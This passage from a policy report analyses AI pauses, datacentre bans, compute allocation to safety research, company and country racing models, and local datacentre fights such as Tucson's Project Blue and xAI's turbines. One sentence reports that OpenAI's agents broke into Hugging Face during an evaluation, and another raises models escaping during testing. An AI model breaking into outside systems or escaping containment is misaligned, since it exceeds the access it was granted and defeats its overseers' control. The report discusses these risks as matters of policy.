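Serving customers still helps a little because Gan assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute, such as research on how people use existing models. These figures also assume that compute doesn't grow during the pause. If it does, an early pause can lower the risk even when nobody learns anything, because developers afterwards get through the most dangerous stages faster. This holds only if moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. The AI Futures Project, however, fears that unused compute could lead to a dangerously fast takeoff after an international pause ends.

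Gan also compared the proposed rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, adjusting each rule to use up to a year of delay:

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | 15 to 71 lower |
| Early pause, with capability-research compute moved to safety | 21 to 68 lower |
| Cap on risk | 74 lower to 24 higher |
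| Older models for AI research | 36 lower to 12 higher |

Minimum shares and the early pause helped under every set of assumptions because they move compute to safety research early. The other two rules mostly slow development late, when developers are already running dangerous models. This supports the AI Futures Project's shift towards limits on compute. But late delays do better if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as the project expected in August.

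Safety research can also get more compute without delaying any new AI capability, if the compute is taken from customers. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan finds that this could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Customers would lose 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months.

A company that already spends most of its compute on capability research does better to take the compute from there. In the model, halving the compute for that research slows it by only about 29%, and such a company has less compute serving customers that it could cut instead. Gan cites one developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than paying customers. That share is high enough to make capability research the better source.

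A shortage of datacentres does not shift compute to safety research. In Gan's model it could still reduce the risk, because researchers would have more months before each new capability arrived. This assumes that what they learn each month depends on safety research's share of compute, not the total. That is optimistic, because some safety research needs large experiments, which a shortage would also slow down.

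The shortage would also make Gan's own policy take up a larger share of compute. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, developers would need 25% of it, rather than 12.5%, to repeat their usual path after a year of safety research, which would leave less for safety and customers. IFP similarly objects to a ban on AI datacentres because, while slowing AI research, it would also take away computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

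## Whether a delay reduces harm or moves it

In Gan's model of a pause, the danger falls because developers spend the extra time on safety research. Many real delays work differently. A county that refuses a datacentre can't control where the developer builds instead, and a company that holds back a model can't stop its competitors from releasing theirs.

### Four kinds of delay

| Delay | Does it reach the dangerous activity? | Does it spare beneficial use? | Can developers avoid it by moving? | Do they use the time for safety? |
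|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on datacentres | It slows AI research, but late, and leaves existing models alone | No, compute becomes scarcer for everyone | Often, if the limit is local | Not because of the limit |
| Grid shortage | The same | No | Often, by moving or generating power on site | Not because of the shortage |
| Withheld release | It limits misuse by outsiders, but not accidents or research inside the company | Partly, if trusted partners get access | They have no need to, but competitors may release similar models | Usually, to build safeguards |
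| Legal approval before release | The same, unless the law covers internal use | Yes, if it applies only to risky models or uses | Sometimes, by launching in another country | Yes, if testers find problems and developers fix them |

Whether a delay reduces harm depends on the danger. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview away from most attackers by holding back its release, but holding back a release does not stop a model from escaping during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a law that applied only to releases would not have stopped them.

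The delays differ most clearly in the last column. Anthropic built safeguards during its hold, and its partners fixed software flaws. When Oracle waits for a gas pipeline in New Mexico, OpenAI gets its compute later but has no new reason to study safety.

### Where blocked datacentres go

A developer that gets around a refusal can change its project in the process, as happened with Project Blue, a $3.6 billion datacentre complex planned near Tucson, Arizona. In June 2025, Pima County agreed to sell the developer, Beale Infrastructure, 290 acres of land. The plan depended on Tucson annexing the site and supplying water, according to Arizona Luminaria (2025). After large protests, the city council ended the talks on 6 August. Beale kept the site, switched to closed-loop air cooling and continued under the county's rules, the Arizona Daily Star reported later that month.

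Tucson's refusal removed the main complaint, since Beale had planned to use drinking-quality water for the first two years. But air cooling generally needs more electricity, and the city lost its bargaining power. Beale Infrastructure (2025) says it had promised to replace all the water it used, under an agreement the city could have enforced. The vote also ended a planned $100 million investment in the city's recycled water system, according to New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*.

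Amazon, the expected operator, withdrew after the change of cooling system, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Beale later got approval for a power supply agreement but had no operator. So the refusal did not end the project, but the datacentre may still open late or stay empty.

Elon Musk's xAI ran more than 30 gas turbines without permits at its first Memphis datacentre, and in July 2025 the county permitted 15 of them. To power a second datacentre, xAI put 27 turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. A court complaint by the NAACP (2026) alleges that these could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, more than three times the limits that Project Jupiter's developers requested for their turbines. The complaint also alleges that people in Tennessee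 breathe the pollution.

Mississippi regulators later granted xAI an air permit, and E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports that opponents accused the regulators of rushing the decision. Meanwhile, the number of temporary turbines had grown to 69, none with a permit. The state ordered xAI to start retiring them on 18 August but let some run up to five months past their original deadline, according to News From The States. The AI Now Institute cites xAI's move to Mississippi as a reason for a national moratorium. But xAI was expanding quickly, so it might have built in Mississippi even if nobody in Memphis had opposed it.

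Daniel Aldrich, a professor quoted by Northeastern University, says that developers facing organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." Some developers plan for this. A Tucson council member quoted by the journalist Roland Murphy said Beale had arrived with several backup sites, some on land outside the city's control. But a developer can meet the same opposition at the next site. Diode Ventures lost a $1.5 billion project in Peculiar, Missouri, when the town removed datacentres from its zoning code. It later considered a site in East Texas, where thousands of people signed a petition against the project, and dropped that site in July 2026, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

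Other developers don't need to move. Palm Beach County in Florida refused to let Project Tango expand into a large AI datacentre, but *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion* (Lopez, 2026) reports that construction continued under approvals from 2016. In Indiana, Google withdrew its proposal minutes before a council vote, which allowed it to reapply after three months rather than the year it would have had to wait after a refusal.

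Moving datacentres abroad can raise or lower carbon emissions. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models the effect of companies choosing datacentre sites around the world largely by cost. Moving capacity from the United States to Canada would cut annual carbon dioxide emissions by 54.4 million tonnes, because Canada's electricity is cleaner. Moving it from Europe to North Africa would add 16.8 million tonnes.

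A model trained in Mississippi can do the same things as one trained in Tennessee, so moving a datacentre affects the danger from AI only through the months lost and any difference in oversight.

### When one company slows down alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each choose how much compute to use to make AI more capable. In the model, a company that speeds up gets the whole commercial advantage of arriving earlier. It also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies, but it considers only its own loss, which is a third of the total. All three therefore race, though they would be better off collectively if they all slowed down.

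| Policy | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company cuts its research to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | Not the same for all three | 57% |
| A common rule holds all three to 0.06% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves only 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence of how strong competition really is. The common rule's benefit depends less on the starting risk. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts that chance to about 4%.

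On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan estimates that if the accord led the three companies in his model to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would also race harder, and the risk would fall only to 54%. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%.

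In the model, companies would also slow down if they all published their capability research immediately, because none of them could then get ahead. The model leaves out the possibility that foreign competitors would read the research too.

A compute shortage has less predictable effects on a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In this model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the size of the market. A datacentre limit could therefore delay AGI in the model and still make companies less careful when they build it.

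Investors make voluntary restraint even harder. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. A company with such commitments needs revenue from better models to pay for them.

### When one country slows down alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to a leading country and a rival six months behind it. The rival gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's research, through publications, leaks and copying. If the leader stops, the rival soon has little left to copy and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

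The table shows the total danger from both countries when the rival keeps racing. In the middle column, the danger ends once either country reaches the final level of capability, for example because its AI can defend against the other's. In the last column, both countries' AI stays dangerous until each has reached that level.

| What the leading country does | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both countries continue |
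|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk left after a pause depends on how the leader uses the time. It is 29% if the leader studies safety, and 71% if the leader spends the same amount of time serving customers, which also lets the rival overtake.

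The last two policies look good if only the leader's country is considered, because they make its own AI safer, but they raise the total danger. They slow the leader mostly once its models are already very capable, which gives the rival time to develop equally dangerous models with less safety research behind them.

The case for a pause by one country depends heavily on whether the danger ends once the first AI arrives. If it does, a 12-month pause by the leader alone works almost as well as one that both countries keep, which leaves a risk of 27%. If it doesn't, the leader's pause achieves very little because the rival's AI is still dangerous. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Gan presents the answer as an assumption.

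A country can also gain time by protecting its research. If the rival copies the leader half as fast, the leader can pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the risk falls from 29% to 18%.

### How much of a lead the United States has

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries with the most AI datacentres will shape who controls AI and what values it reflects. They fear that authoritarian countries would use a lead for repression at home and military dominance abroad. Such governments also tend to hide failures, which would make a catastrophic accident more likely. They want to shift the balance towards democracies, not speed up building worldwide, so moving a planned datacentre from the Gulf to Finland would help even though it adds no compute.

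Some people who fear an AI catastrophe reply that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down. The available estimates of its lead are very different:

| Measure | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the world's advanced AI compute | 2025 | About 75% |
| American compute compared with China's | June 2025 | About 5 times as much |
| Private AI investment, United States and China | 2025 | $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion |
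| Gap between the best public closed models and the best Chinese open-weight model | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| The same gap in hacking ability, for the best open-weight model | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The investment figures come from *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), which warns that they leave out much of the Chinese state's spending.

If American compute stopped growing, China would need about 18 months to close a fivefold gap if its own compute tripled every year, or about 28 months if it doubled. Chinese models are behind by much less time than that, probably because Chinese developers learn from American work. They are somewhat further behind than the table shows, though, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. These estimates allow for a pause of several months, but they are weak support for a pause of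 several years that China doesn't join.

Whether a delay reduces harm or moves it also depends on the type of delay. If American companies pause capability research but continue building datacentres, they keep their compute lead and can restart quickly. A national freeze on datacentres shrinks that lead, even if it slows research less.

China may not be trying to win such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China's public actions don't clearly suggest it wants to reach superintelligence first, but that it may feel forced to try if Americans keep describing a race. But in late 2025 the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

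### Whether a rival would agree to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. A simplified example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose racing would raise a country's chance of winning from 20% to 50%, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth nothing. The expected value of racing is then 0.425 (a 50% chance of winning times an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe), minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe. The expected value of pausing is 0.2, so racing is worse if a catastrophe would be more than 1.5 times as bad as winning is good.

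When two countries are nearly level in AI, the fear of losing can lead both to race even if both expect the race to end badly. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, but the other may see a pause as a chance to catch up. If the gap is moderate, both may want to pause, provided they trust each other. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that growing public concern is creating more. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

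Trust is easier if each side can catch the other cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 units of value from an agreement that both sides keep, 3.2 from cheating unnoticed and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32%, because its average value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

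A pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Compute keeps growing, so a rival that secretly restarted at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but only 8.6 months if it restarted after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors then have less time to notice and must check more often, which costs more. In the example, the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Matching safety research on both sides extends this limit to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8 months.

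Gan invented the values in this example, and the dates change a lot with other assumptions. If both sides weigh the same dangers as in his main scenario, an agreement is stable only from about month 6 to month 10. The rising cost of inspections is a more useful result than the dates. In the model, that cost rises because compute grows, and an agreement that also stopped compute growth would remove the cause. Limits on datacentres could therefore be more valuable in an international agreement than in one country.

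### What happens when a pause ends

The same growth in compute can make progress jump after a pause. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes capability research twice as fast. Developers who pause at the start and then put half of their compute back into that research would make up much of the lost time:

| Length of the pause | Time from restart to the final level | How late the final level arrives |
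|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | On time |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A three-year pause therefore delays the final level by less than two years, and people then have less than four months to adapt to changes that would otherwise have taken 18 months. Gan still finds that longer pauses reduce the risk of catastrophe, although the benefit would be smaller if developers skipped tests in the rush after a pause.

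Governments can prevent the jump by limiting how fast research may restart, as Gan's policy for a single country does.

A datacentre ban stops developers from filling new buildings with chips, but researchers keep improving algorithms, and developers can keep buying land and ordering electrical transformers. When the ban ends, many sites could open in quick succession and run much better algorithms than before the ban. The supply of construction crews and grid connections would still limit how many could open at once, so compute would probably catch up more gradually than after a research pause.

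### A national moratorium divides people who fear AI

When Senator Sanders announced his plan for a national moratorium, he cited job losses, harm to children and the danger of losing control of superintelligent AI. In the online debate that followed, people who shared his fear of losing control disagreed about the plan.

Supporters thought that if every country adopted a ban, the race to build superintelligence would largely end. They expected a ban to slow algorithmic progress as well as training. They also valued it as a signal to other governments and people considering a career in AI that stopping is a legitimate goal, and they thought Congress could strengthen an imperfect law later. One supporter compared the extra time to remission from a terminal cancer, which is worth having even if it doesn't last.

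Opponents thought the plan was badly targeted because it would stop ordinary datacentres as well as the clusters used to train frontier models. Some expected that better algorithms would eventually let one machine do what now takes a whole datacentre, and feared that a shortage of compute would lead researchers to find those algorithms sooner. Others thought existing chips were enough to build superintelligence. Some also worried that American politicians had encouraged China to race and might now slow down alone.

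The bill that followed partly addresses the first objection, since it covers only large AI datacentres, but it treats a site that serves hospitals the same as one that trains a frontier model. Better algorithms would weaken a ban without making it useless. Timing is a more serious problem, because a ban would come too late to do much about the automation of AI research if that happens in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects.

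The value of the signal is hard to judge because China might see an American ban as an invitation to negotiate or as a chance to catch up, and nobody has good evidence about which is more likely. A ban that ended automatically if China refused to join would reduce the risk of China catching up, but it would be easier to abandon.

### Who gains and who loses

A shortage of compute benefits companies that already have it. Their datacentres earn more when prices rise, while start-ups and universities pay more to rent chips. Large developers have also reserved capacity for years ahead. They would probably cut free services before paid ones, so people who can't afford a subscription would lose more than paying customers such as banks.

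Residents who stop a datacentre avoid its noise, pollution and possible effect on their bills, but they also give up jobs and tax revenue. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) cites studies in which private employment rose by 3.5 to 5% over five to six years in counties that got their first large datacentre. This seems high, since *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) puts the permanent staff of a typical datacentre in Georgia at 30 to 60. In a county with 20,000 private jobs, a 3.5% rise would be 700 jobs, most of which would have to come from construction and other businesses, or from growth that would have happened anyway.

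In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) makes the free-market case that a banned datacentre "simply goes elsewhere" and takes its investment and taxes with it. He points to a Georgia plan that regulators expect to save a typical household about $50 a year, with much of the saving coming from large new customers. If he is right about relocation, refusing a datacentre mostly moves its harms and benefits to another community. But some projects are abandoned or delayed for years. Tom's Hardware reports that the developers of Digital Gateway, a cancelled datacentre project in Virginia, haven't said where its capacity will go.

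Poorer communities are rarely among those that stop or stall datacentres. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, studied the areas around 46 projects that opponents had stopped or stalled. Only two areas ranked among the poorest fifth of American communities, and only four among the fifth with the highest share of people of colour. An even spread would give about nine in each group. Poorer places may find it harder to organise, or developers may propose fewer datacentres there. A comparison with projects that went ahead would help to distinguish between these explanations.

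If developers respond to opposition by looking for places less able to resist, delays in middle-income towns will increase the burden on poorer ones. Southaven already had worse air than average before xAI's turbines arrived.

Poorer places can still block a datacentre with outside help. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, where household incomes near the site are about $23,000 below the national median, a developer wanted to build a datacentre campus with a 3,500 MW gas plant. Three days before the vote in April 2025, an environmental law group released a study by Harvard researchers that estimated the plant's health costs at $625 million. The county board refused to let the developer withdraw its application, then rejected it six to one, so the developer couldn't simply submit it again.
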